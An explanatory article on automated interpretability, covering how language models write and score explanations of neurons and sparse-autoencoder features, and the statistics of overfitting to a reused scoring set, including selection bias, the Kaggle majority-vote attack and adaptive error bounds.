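# Automated hypothesis generation in interpretability and overfitting to the scoring dataset

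## Explanations of model components and how they are searched for

Interpretability research studies which parts of a neural network respond to which inputs and how those parts combine to produce an output. A large language model has too many parts for people to inspect by hand, so since about 2023 researchers have used other language models to write short explanations of individual parts and score each explanation against data. Some systems use the scores to write a better explanation and repeat the cycle. This saves labour and tends to raise scores, but it brings the problem of overfitting, which is well known in other sciences. Anyone who tries many hypotheses on the same data and keeps the best will tend to keep one that fits chance patterns in that data, and its score will overstate how well it would do on new data.

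### Neurons, attention heads, features and circuits

The language models discussed here are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), attention layers move information between token positions, while multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token separately.

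A neuron is a single unit in an MLP layer that produces one number per token, called its activation. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that activate almost only on French text. Setting one of them to zero in a model with 70 million parameters raised the model's prediction loss on French text by 8% on average and barely changed its loss on other text. Even in this clear case, the neuron also activated on French names in non-French text.

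Most neurons are messier and respond to several unrelated patterns. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a common remedy. An SAE is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations $x$ as a combination of a few active directions from a long list, and each direction is a feature. Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\|f\|_1,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $x$ and $f$ is the list of feature activations. The second term pushes most features to zero on any given token. One feature that Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined in *SAGE* activates on locking constructs in program code (a device that stops two processes from changing the same data at once) and stays silent on a sentence about turning the lock on a door.

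An attention head is one of several parallel units in an attention layer, and it determines which earlier tokens a given position draws on. Induction heads, for example, match a pattern that occurred earlier in the text and copy what followed it. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. In a July 2024 blog post, the research group EleutherAI examined the features of a circuit for classifying biographies. Some early features activated on pronouns or gendered names. A later feature raised the probability of words such as "she" and "her", but it activated on a jumble of function words and punctuation, so no description of its inputs would have explained it well.

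Most automated explanations are short phrases that describe inputs. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists neurons with descriptions such as "French connectors or conjunctions". Such a phrase can be used to predict where the neuron will be active, and that prediction can be scored.

### How an explanation gets a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced simulation scoring. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, lay out the steps. The OpenAI team ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 text excerpts and showed GPT-4 the 20 on which a given neuron was most active. GPT-4 wrote an explanation. A separate GPT-4 instance, the simulator, then read the explanation and predicted the neuron's activation on each token of some evaluation text. The score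 is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations $s_i$ and the real ones $a_i$:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(a_i-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}}$$

Here $\bar s$ and $\bar a$ are averages. A value of 1 means the predictions have a perfect positive linear relation to the neuron's activations, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

An explanation's score depends heavily on the text used to evaluate it. Neurons are inactive most of the time, so a small random sample may contain no activations to predict. Researchers usually mix the most strongly activating excerpts with random ones. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, note that each of the GPT-4 scores they examined is based on ten excerpts, five of each kind, and they show that such a sample can miss errors. Suppose a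 neuron activates only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation covers is wrong, but the error shows up only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of this is $1-0.999^5$, or about 0.5%, and the faulty explanation can get a perfect score the rest of the time.

Detection scoring replaces the simulator with a simpler task. A language model, called the LLM judge, reads the explanation and some whole excerpts, then picks out the excerpts on which the component should be active. EleutherAI used 50 active excerpts per feature, five from each tenth of the feature's activation distribution, and 20 random inactive ones. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are highlighted, and the judge decides whether the highlighting is correct. The version on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features,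 creates incorrect examples by highlighting random tokens in the same proportion as in the correct ones. An explanation that names the right tokens but omits the context they need can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so it is useful to run both.

Both tasks end in a count. True positives (TP) are active excerpts that the judge, going by the explanation, marks as active; false positives (FP) are inactive excerpts marked as active; false negatives (FN) are active excerpts left unmarked. From these come

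$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

EleutherAI's illustration is a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" has high recall and low precision, because it also covers every other use of the word. "Stop after don't" has high precision and low recall. $F_1$ is high only when both are. Testing an explanation solely against a component's strongest activations measures recall and nothing else, a weakness that *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) finds in most existing evaluations. (Gurnee and colleagues use the same formulas with the roles swapped. They treat the neuron as a detector for a labelled property such as "is French", so low precision there suggests a neuron broader than the label.)

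None of these scores is a gold standard. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, compared them with human ratings and found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. They also reported the cost of each method. With 100 excerpts per feature and Llama 70B as the scorer, detection cost about $590 per 100,000 features, against $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. Cheap scoring makes it practical to score many candidate explanations for the same feature.

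Scoring sets can be very small. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) studies crosscoders, relatives of the SAE that reconstruct several layers from one shared list of features. GPT-4o, the judge, is given an explanation with 10 top-activating and 15 randomly selected examples, each a token with five tokens of context on either side, and labels each example 1 or 0. For the standard crosscoders, average sensitivity (recall) was 0.90 and average specificity (the share of inactive examples correctly labeled inactive) was 0.91.

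Averages over many features are fairly steady, but the score of a single explanation is coarse because each of the ten active examples moves sensitivity by 0.1. If the examples behave like independent draws, an explanation that fits 80% of the feature's strong activations will match all ten about 11% of the time ($0.8^{10}$) and get a perfect sensitivity score. This did little harm in the crosscoder study, which wrote an explanation for each feature and resampled the examples before checking it. A search that used 25 such examples to pick the best of many explanations would select partly for chance matches.

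### The propose-score-refine loop

A language model produces a one-shot explanation by reading some activating excerpts and writing its answer in a single pass. In a propose-score-refine loop, the model gets results back and tries again. A proposer writes explanations, and a scorer tests them on a scoring set, which is the set of examples used during the search. The same language model can do both.

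Systems differ in the feedback the scorer returns. OpenAI's announcement of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports higher scores when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on the neuron's activations on them. Han and colleagues' system returns activations on newly written test sentences. The system in *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) returns scores and diagnostics for up to ten rounds.

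In an invented example, an SAE feature responds to informal French. The scoring set has 20 excerpts that activate the feature and 20 that don't, and 12 of the inactive excerpts are in formal French. The proposer starts from a few top-activating excerpts, all in French, and outputs the explanation "French text".

| Round | Explanation | Active excerpts marked (of 20) | Inactive excerpts marked (of 20) | $F_1$ | What the proposer receives |
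|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | French text | 20 | 12 | 0.77 | The score and the 12 false positives: news reports, a court ruling, recipes |
| 2 | French slang and swearing | 12 | 1 | 0.73 | The score, the false positive and the 8 missed excerpts, in which friends write to each other in plain words |
| 3 | Informal French | 18 | 2 | 0.90 | The score, the 2 false positives and the 2 missed excerpts |

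The score fell in round 2, but that round supplied the eight excerpts that led the proposer to "informal French", which is how the loop should work. However, all the information in the last column is about the same 40 excerpts, and the proposer cannot tell which of their properties belong to the feature and which are coincidental.

In the next iteration, the proposer generates "informal French, or French with an exclamation mark", because the two missed excerpts both happen to contain an exclamation mark. No formal French excerpt in the scoring set contains one, so the new explanation covers both missed excerpts without adding false positives, and $F_1$ rises to 0.95. But it is a worse explanation than the previous one, because French advertisements and headlines also use exclamation marks.

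A held-out set, meaning examples that had no influence on which explanation the proposer wrote or the researcher chose, would expose the mistake. Suppose that on 40 new excerpts the patched explanation marks 18 of the 20 active ones and 7 of the 20 inactive ones. Its $F_1$ there is 0.80, which is 0.15 lower than on the scoring set, and this difference is the generalization gap. The new excerpts stay held out only as long as nobody acts on the result. If a researcher sees the 0.80, runs the proposer again and tests on the same excerpts, those excerpts have become part of the scoring set.

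Two mechanisms can produce such a gap. The first is selection bias. When many explanations have noisy scores, the highest score is probably due in part to luck. The overstatement grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of examples, and it occurs even if the proposer never sees any results. The second is adaptive overfitting, in which earlier scores shape later hypotheses, as the two missed excerpts shaped the clause about exclamation marks.

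### Overfitting to the examples, the corpus and the scorer

The exclamation-mark clause overfit 40 particular excerpts. An explanation can also overfit the kind of text the excerpts came from, or the biases of the scoring model. Testing on a fresh sample from the same source, with the same scoring model, can detect only overfitting to the particular excerpts.

If all the informal French in the corpus comes from film subtitles, the feature might respond to French dialogue or to short lines of French, and the explanation "informal French" would score as well as the correct one. Another thousand excerpts from the same subtitles would not distinguish these explanations, because dialogue, short lines and informality occur together in all of them. Distinguishing them would require other kinds of text, such as informal French essays or formal French dialogue.

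Real components do behave differently on different datasets. Gurnee and colleagues studied one neuron that activates on many unrelated phrases, using 300 million tokens from the test portion of the Pile, a large text collection. When they looked at 10 billion tokens from the training portion, 16 of the 20 strongest activations were on a fragment of German words beginning "Schönhe". Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in one large SAE never activated in a 10-million-token sample of the RedPajama corpus, compared with 1% on a version of the Pile, which was closer to the SAE's training data. A feature that never activates in one corpus may activate often in another, and drawing more samples from the first corpus would not show this.

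How excerpts are picked matters in the same way as the corpus. Paulo and colleagues showed that explanations written from top-activating excerpts are too narrow and lose accuracy on weaker activations, and that scoring only on the strongest activations would hide this. OpenAI warned more generally in its 2023 announcement that even high-scoring explanations "could do very poorly on out-of-distribution texts" because they only describe a correlation.

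The scorer is a further source of error, because judges interpret vague wording differently. Huang and colleagues point out that readers differ over whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes the end points. A search loop that tries enough wordings can select one that scores well because of how its own judge interprets it. Testing on new excerpts does not help, because the judge will interpret the phrase the same way.

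An explanation's score depends on which model judges it. EleutherAI found that the size of the judge changed detection and fuzzing scores for the same explanation, and Paulo and colleagues got higher simulation scores on average from Claude 3.5 Sonnet than from Llama 70B. Liu and colleagues tested for this problem in a loop where a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote, revised and scored the explanations. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, re-scored the final explanations using the same evidence and rules. It agreed with 87.1% of the pass-or-fail decisions on what a feature does to the model's output, and with 80.4% of those on how a feature's inputs relate to its outputs. These rates alone do not show whether DeepSeek scored its own explanations too leniently or the two models differ on hard cases. Two human raters, who judged 40 features without seeing the scores, agreed with DeepSeek's input-to-output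 verdicts 95.0% and 92.5% of the time, which suggests that lenient self-scoring did not cause much of the disagreement on those verdicts.

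## Mathematical results on scoring many hypotheses against one dataset

Overfitting to the excerpts in a scoring set comes from sampling noise, so we can calculate its likely size. No general formula covers overfitting to a corpus or to a judge, because these depend on particular facts about text and language models.

### The best of several noisy scores

Suppose a proposer writes $k$ explanations of a feature before it receives any scores. An LLM judge applies each explanation to the same $n$ excerpts, and the explanation's score is the share of excerpts the judge marks correctly. Each explanation has a true accuracy $p$, the share the judge would mark correctly over all the text the excerpts came from. To isolate the effect of luck, let all $k$ explanations have the same true accuracy, so that choosing between them cannot improve it.

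A score is an average of $n$ right-or-wrong results, so its standard error is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With a true accuracy $p$ of 0.70 and 25 excerpts, the standard deviation $\sigma$ of a score is about 0.092. Explanation $i$ scores roughly $p+\sigma Z_i$, where $Z_i$ is a standard normal variable. The best of $k$ scores averages about $p+\sigma m_k$, where $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ such variables.

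If the $Z_i$ are independent, their maximum is below $z$ only when every one of them is, which has probability $\Phi(z)^k$. ($\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and $\varphi$ is its density.) Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and averaging over it gives

$$m_k=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,k\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\,dz.$$

The integral has no simple closed form for large $k$, but it is easy to evaluate numerically. It is about 1.16 for 5 candidates, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

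| Independent candidates, all with true accuracy 0.70 | Expected best score, 25 excerpts | The same, from exact binomial counts | Expected best score, 2,500 excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

The exact figures are slightly lower because a score cannot exceed 1, while a normal curve has no upper limit. Either way, the winner of a search over 100 candidates looks excellent but would score about 0.70 on new excerpts. An explanation with a true accuracy of 0.70 has a 0.9% chance of getting at least 23 of 25 excerpts right, but the chance that at least one of 100 such explanations does so is 59%.

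A short argument shows how slowly the inflation grows with the number of candidates. For any positive $t$,

$$e^{t m_k}\le \mathbb{E}\left[e^{t\max_i Z_i}\right]\le\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}\left[e^{tZ_i}\right]=k\,e^{t^2/2}.$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second holds because the largest of several positive numbers is never more than their sum. Taking logarithms gives $m_k\le \ln k/t+t/2$, which is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2\ln k}$, so

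$$m_k\le\sqrt{2\ln k}.$$

For 100 candidates this limit is 3.03, somewhat above the true value of 2.51. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises $m_k$ only to about 3.85. The number of examples matters more, since using 100 times as many makes the inflation ten times smaller.

Noise can also make a search choose the wrong explanation. For example, a search might score 100 explanations on 25 excerpts, where one explanation has a true accuracy of 0.80 and the other 99 have 0.70. If their errors are independent, at least one of the worse explanations scores strictly higher than the better one about 85% of the time. With 2,500 excerpts, the better one would almost always score highest, because its lead of 0.10 is about eight standard errors of the difference between two scores.

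These formulas correct a reported score only if $k$ counts every candidate that could have been selected, including those the researcher or the system discarded.

### Similar explanations have correlated scores

The table assumes that candidates' errors are independent, which is seldom true in a real search. A judge applying "informal French" and "casual French between friends" will mark mostly the same excerpts, so a scoring set that happens to favour one will favour the other. A hundred near-copies are therefore much less likely than a hundred unrelated explanations to include one that scores well by chance.

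Suppose every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$. The noise in each score then splits into a part that all candidates share, $Z_0$, and a part of its own, $Z_i$:

$$S_i=p+\sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z_0+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_i\right).$$

The shared part doesn't affect which candidate wins, and it averages to zero over many scoring sets. Only the separate parts inflate the expected best score, which is $p+\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_k$. With 25 excerpts and 100 candidates, this falls from 0.93 with uncorrelated scores to 0.86 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.77 at 0.9. On any one scoring set, the shared part can still make all the scores too high or too low.

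The correlation can be estimated from how often two candidates agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong on the same example. For two candidates with accuracy $p$ and independent errors, the expected agreement is $a_0=p^2+(1-p)^2$. If their actual agreement is $a$, a little algebra gives

$$\rho=\frac{a-a_0}{1-a_0}.$$

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this kind of agreement for 66 classifiers built for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Agreement averaged 0.85 over all 2,145 pairs, and would have averaged 0.62 if the classifiers had made independent mistakes. Putting these averages into the formula gives a correlation of about 0.6, which would cut the inflation by more than a third. The best of 100 explanations in the example above would then appear to score about 0.84. Models from automated searches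 over training settings and network designs were also very similar to one another. Explanations written by revising earlier explanations probably are too, but image classifiers are only indirect evidence for that.

### How feedback makes the problem worse

So far the proposer has written every candidate without seeing a score. Feedback adds adaptive overfitting to the selection bias calculated above.

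Even a mild dependence on the data matters. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two statistical analyses after looking at the data. It picks the first with probability $1-p_1$, where $p_1$ is that analysis's p-value, so stronger apparent evidence makes the choice more likely. If there is no real effect, $p_1$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Among the cases where the agent picks the first analysis, however, its density is $2(1-u)$, and the chance of a p-value at or below 0.05 is

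$$\int_0^{0.05}2(1-u)\,du=0.0975.$$

The rate of false positives has nearly doubled, with only two analyses to choose from.

Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) uses Freedman's paradox to illustrate the same problem. An analyst uses the data to pick a subset of variables, fits a linear model to them, and runs a standard significance test on the same data. The test does not account for the variables the analyst considered and left out.

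### The majority-vote attack

Feedback can do far more damage than this. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how participants in competitions on the website Kaggle, who submit predictions and see their scores against hidden labels, can climb the rankings without learning anything about the task.

Let the $n$ hidden labels be independent coin flips, each yes or no. Nothing predicts them, so every possible rule has a true accuracy of 50%. The attack then has four steps:

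1. Write down $k$ complete sets of answers at random.
2. Submit each set and record its score. Most scores will fall within a few points of 50%, with a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt n$.
3. Keep the sets that scored above 50% and flip every answer in those that scored below. A set that was 48% right becomes 52% right.
4. For each example, take the majority vote of the $k$ sets, and submit the result.

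To see how well the vote scores, write yes as $+1$ and no as $-1$. Let $y_j$ be the hidden label of example $j$ and $g_{ij}$ the answer that set $i$ gives for it. The score of set $i$ is equivalent to the correlation

$$c_i=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}g_{ij}\,y_j,$$

which is twice the accuracy minus 1. For random answers, $c_i$ is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$. Flipping the bad sets turns $c_i$ into its absolute value $|c_i|$. The mean absolute value of a standard normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$, so after flipping, the average correlation is about $0.8/\sqrt n$. Each set is now right on any given example with probability of about $0.5+0.4/\sqrt n$.

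This is a tiny advantage, but the vote accumulates it. Count $+1$ for each set that is right on example $j$ and $-1$ for each set that is wrong. The total has mean $0.8k/\sqrt n$ and standard deviation of about $\sqrt k$. The vote is right when the total is positive, so its apparent accuracy is about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.8\,k/\sqrt n}{\sqrt k}\right)=\Phi\!\left(0.8\sqrt{k/n}\right).$$

The following figures are for 1,000 hidden labels.

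| Random sets submitted | Best single set | Majority vote | True accuracy of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

The vote inflates the score more than picking the best set does because it combines the luck of all the guesses. As long as $k$ is small compared with $n$, the vote's score is too high by about $0.64\sqrt k$ standard errors. At 100 submissions that is more than six standard errors, compared with 2.5 for the best single set. The vote's score depends only on the ratio of submissions to examples, so with a scoring set of 25 excerpts, 25 random submissions would be enough for the vote to reach about 79%.

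Blum and Hardt's version discards the sets that scored below 50% instead of flipping them. That leaves about half as many sets in the vote, and the same derivation gives 57% at 100 submissions and 71% at 1,000. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) uses the flipping version in its reference code and proves that the inflation is at least of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ with constant probability.

Rounding the scores does little to stop the attack, which still works if each score is off by as much as $1/\sqrt n$. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, which introduces an error much smaller than $1/\sqrt n$ for any realistic dataset. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, 4,000 of 12,000 random labels determined the public score. The final submission scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but close to 50% on the other 8,000.

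Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, derived the constant 0.8 in a related problem. Their analyst has $n$ data points with $d$ attributes each, all of them pure noise drawn from a standard normal distribution. For each attribute the analyst asks only whether its average in the sample is positive or negative. The analyst then builds a linear model that gives every attribute the same weight, with the sign observed in the data. The model's true average output is zero. On the sample, each attribute contributes the absolute value of its own average, and the expected total is

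$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\frac dn}.$$

With as many attributes as data points, a model of pure noise appears to have an average output of 0.8.

In both examples the analyst uses feedback only once. All the random guesses could be written before any are scored, and only the final combination depends on the scores. Severe overfitting therefore does not require a long chain of revisions. In a propose-score-refine loop, the nearest equivalent is an explanation made of many clauses that the system kept because each one raised the score a little. The exclamation-mark clause in the earlier example was one of these, and a dozen more like it could raise the score further without describing the feature any better.

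### Error bounds for fixed hypotheses

The calculations above give expected scores in particular situations. Error bounds limit how far any of $k$ scores is likely to be from its true value, whatever the hypotheses are.

For a single hypothesis chosen without looking at the data, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an error larger than $\varepsilon$ to $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2n}$. With $k$ hypotheses, the probability that at least one score is off by that much is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities:

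$$\Pr\left(\text{some score is off by more than }\varepsilon\right)\le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2n}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The error therefore scales as $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. With 1,000 examples and a 5% failure probability, the margin is 6.4 percentage points for 100 hypotheses and 7.3 for 1,000. With 25 examples and 100 hypotheses, it is 41 points, which is too wide to be useful.

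The bound requires that the examples be independent draws from the population the claim is about. If researchers score explanations on a mixture of strong activations and random excerpts, the guarantee applies to accuracy on that mixture, not on ordinary text. The score must also be an average of bounded per-example results. Accuracy qualifies, but $F_1$ and the Pearson correlation are ratios of several averages and need separate treatment. The hypotheses must be written without using the scoring set, but the bound holds however similar they are to one another, because adding up the probabilities does not require independence between them.

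Hoeffding's inequality often gives a much looser bound than necessary, because it has to hold for the noisiest possible scores. For ImageNet's test set of 50,000 images, with a margin of one percentage point and a 5% failure probability, it covers about 550 fixed models. Mania and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation for models that are 75.6% accurate, and the number rose to 257,397. Accounting for the models' similarity roughly quadrupled that number. Better analysis can only help so much, because Blum and Hardt proved that in the worst case no method of estimating the best score among $k$ hypotheses from $n$ examples can have an error smaller than order $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, even if the hypotheses are fixed in advance.

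### Error bounds for adaptively chosen hypotheses

The majority-vote attack exceeds the error bound for fixed hypotheses. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 random submissions, the vote's score is 29 points too high, about four times the 7.3-point margin. Hoeffding's inequality is still correct, but it does not apply to the final submission because the analyst used the scores to construct that submission.

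A valid bound has to cover every hypothesis the analyst might have tested, had the scores come out differently. Mania and colleagues give a simple way to count them. A score on $n$ examples can take at most $n+1$ values if each answer is right or wrong. An analyst who follows a fixed procedure therefore has one possible first hypothesis, at most $n+1$ possible second hypotheses, and at most $(n+1)^{k-1}$ possible hypotheses in round $k$. The procedure determines this whole tree before anyone looks at the data, so Hoeffding's inequality does apply to each hypothesis in it. (If the procedure involves random choices, as a language model's sampling does, the same argument works once those choices are fixed.) Adding up the probabilities gives a margin of about

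$$\varepsilon\approx\sqrt{\frac{(k-1)\ln(n+1)+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This formula contains $k$ where the earlier one had the logarithm of $k$. Apart from a logarithmic factor in $n$, the error bound is of order $\sqrt{k/n}$. The attack produces error at the same rate, so no proof can give a much better bound that holds for all analysts. With 1,000 examples, the margin is 18 points after ten rounds, compared with 5.5 points for ten fixed hypotheses. After 100 rounds it is 59 points, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

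Keeping the expected inflation below five points takes about 1,050 examples for the best of 1,000 fixed random guesses and about 40,000 for the majority vote of the same guesses. In general, as Dwork and colleagues explain, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of fixed hypotheses, but in direct proportion to the number of adaptive ones if the analyst receives exact scores. Proportional growth is no better than collecting a fresh scoring set for every hypothesis.

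Returning less exact scores reduces overfitting. According to Hardt, the best known error when $k$ is at most $n$ is roughly $k^{1/4}/\sqrt n$, and adding noise to the answers achieves this. Beyond about $n^2$ adaptive queries, no efficient algorithm can guarantee accurate answers to every possible analyst, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

### Why the worst case does not predict an ordinary search

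The adaptive bound holds even for an analyst who overfits deliberately or through an unlucky choice of method. The majority-vote attack succeeds because its guesses are unrelated to one another and it uses every score, including the bad ones. Few people or programs looking for a real pattern work this way. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which covers more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, found little evidence of substantial overfitting, and research agents may also overfit much less than the bound allows.

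Reusing test data sometimes does little harm, and Blum and Hardt suggest this may be because researchers often act on a score only when it beats the previous best. Most scores then have no influence on what they try next. Among equally good independent candidates, the $i$th sets a new record with probability $1/i$, so a run of 100 candidates produces about five records on average, and a run of 1,000 produces between seven and eight. Blum and Hardt's Ladder method for public rankings enforces a version of this habit.

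The number of possible answers also affects how quickly overfitting occurs. If there are only two, a wrong answer identifies the right one, which is why the attack can flip its bad guesses. Ruling out one of 1,000 labels still leaves 999. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) showed in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the number of queries needed for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. Their best attack on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images, inflated accuracy by about three percentage points after 5,000 queries. The two-answer formula gives ten points for the same number of queries and examples. Explanations of model components get little of this protection, since the judge answers a yes-or-no question in both detection and fuzzing.

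They may get more from being short. Dwork and colleagues note that adaptivity stops mattering if the dataset is large enough to guarantee accurate scores for every hypothesis in a limited class. Explanations of at most ten tokens form such a class. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $50{,}000^{10}$ of them, a number whose natural logarithm is only about 108. If the judge always gives the same answer for the same explanation and excerpt, the bound for fixed hypotheses applies to all of them at once:

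$$\varepsilon\approx\sqrt{\frac{108+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For ten-token explanations and a 5% failure probability, the margin is about 24 points with 1,000 excerpts and 7.5 points with 10,000, no matter how many rounds the search runs or how it uses the results. The real risk is probably much lower, because most ten-token strings are nonsense that no proposer would write. Longer explanations widen the margin, which reaches about 23 points for 10,000 excerpts at 100 tokens. Many scoring sets contain only a few dozen excerpts, which is too few for the bound to be useful at either length.

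The $\sqrt{k/n}$ bound can underestimate overfitting in interpretability systems because it assumes that the analyst learns only one number per round. Many propose-score-refine loops return much more, such as the excerpts the judge got wrong and the feature's real activations on them. One round of this feedback can reveal the correct answer for every excerpt it lists, and a proposer free to write at any length could describe those excerpts one by one. The score could then approach 100% after two rounds, far above what the bound allows for two exact scores on a large dataset. The limit based on explanation length still holds, because it covers every explanation of that length, however the proposer arrived at it.

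## How interpretability systems run the loop and what gains they report

Published systems differ in how much information they give the proposer and in which data they use to compute their reported scores. A score computed on the examples used in the search reflects selection bias and adaptive overfitting as well as real improvement. Papers often don't say whether their scores were computed this way, so readers have to infer it from the method.

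### A search over logical formulas

Automated search for explanations is older than the use of language models to write them. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, explained neurons in an image classifier with formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Their dataset came with labels for 1,105 concepts, down to the individual pixel. For each neuron they marked the set $A$ of pixels where its activation was in the top 0.5%, and compared it with the set $E$ of pixels that a formula covers:

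$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap E|}{|A\cup E|}.$$

This score, called intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. A beam search keeps the ten best formulas, extends each with another concept and scores the results, repeating until the formulas reach a maximum length. The mean score rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68%. For one neuron, the best single concept was "bullring", with a score of 0.05. The ten-concept formula listed many kinds of sports fields and scored 0.17.

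These scores come from the same data used to select the formulas, and the main text describes no held-out split. Allowing longer formulas cannot lower the best score on that data, because the shorter ones are still available. Some increase would therefore appear even for a neuron with random activity. The search also tries many candidates, about 33,000 formulas per step if it can attach each concept with AND, OR or AND NOT. The large number of pixels limits how much chance can raise the score, though less than the pixel count suggests, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information.

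Mu and Andreas ran the same search on a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, using 10,000 sentence pairs and concepts such as "the second sentence contains *sleeping*". Scores kept rising as formulas grew past 30 concepts. The neurons may be that complicated, but clauses that fit chance patterns would also raise scores. In the image classifier, no two neurons shared a ten-concept formula. Mu and Andreas took this as a sign of specialisation, but formulas that fit noise would tend to be unique too.

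Their best evidence against overfitting comes from new inputs. One neuron, which the search explained as detecting non-blue water, contributed to the classification "swimming hole". Colouring the water blue in an image changed the answer to "grotto" in several models. In the sentence model, changing "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" led the model to wrongly predict contradiction, as another neuron's formula had suggested. The researchers made these examples by hand for a small number of neurons, so the examples support those explanations but do not test the average gain of 68%.

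### Revision and experiments by language models

OpenAI's 2023 project, the first large one to use language models, included the revision step mentioned earlier, which used activations on possible counterexamples. The announcement reports higher scores but does not state the size of the gain or which text was used to score the revised explanations. If the evaluation excerpts were separate from the counterexamples, the score after a single revision would be almost unbiased, but choosing among several revisions by their scores would bias it more.

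OpenAI explained 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, and just over 1,000 of them, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Selecting the top-scoring neurons also introduces selection bias, which is one reason to retest them on new inputs, as Huang and colleagues later did.

The Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, or MAIA (2024), lets a language model design its own experiments on vision models. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) describes the method and builds on it. MAIA writes Python code that calls a small set of tools to retrieve the real images that activate a neuron most, generate images from a text prompt, edit one detail of an image, and measure the neuron's activation on any of these. It then updates its hypotheses and runs further experiments until it is confident. *AnyBottle* (2026)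 uses a shortened version of MAIA's instructions and tells the agent to conclude after 25 rounds.

MAIA does not use a numerical score to guide its search, so there is no obvious maximum for selection bias to inflate. But the agent still chooses its final explanation after seeing the results, and it can drop a hypothesis without writing it down, which makes the candidates hard to count. Reruns make counting them harder still. When *Beyond Top Activations* repeated the method with GPT-4o, the agent produced no description on the first attempt for about 10 neurons in one vision model and 20 in another, so the researchers ran it again for those neurons. Repeating only failed runs does not necessarily bias the scores, but a list of final explanations would not show the reruns.

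Later agents apply the same idea to language models, and one by Haklay and colleagues applies it to circuits. Some also carry information from one search to the next. Liu and colleagues' system stores successful strategies as skills and uses them to explain other features. New excerpts still give a fair test of one explanation, but measuring how well the whole system handles unfamiliar features requires features that did not contribute to its stored skills.

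### Feedback from newly generated images

Li and colleagues added an explicit test to MAIA's design. Their Self-reflective Automated Interpretability Agent (SAIA) looks for visual attributes that a model relies on to recognise an object. For example, it found that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers.

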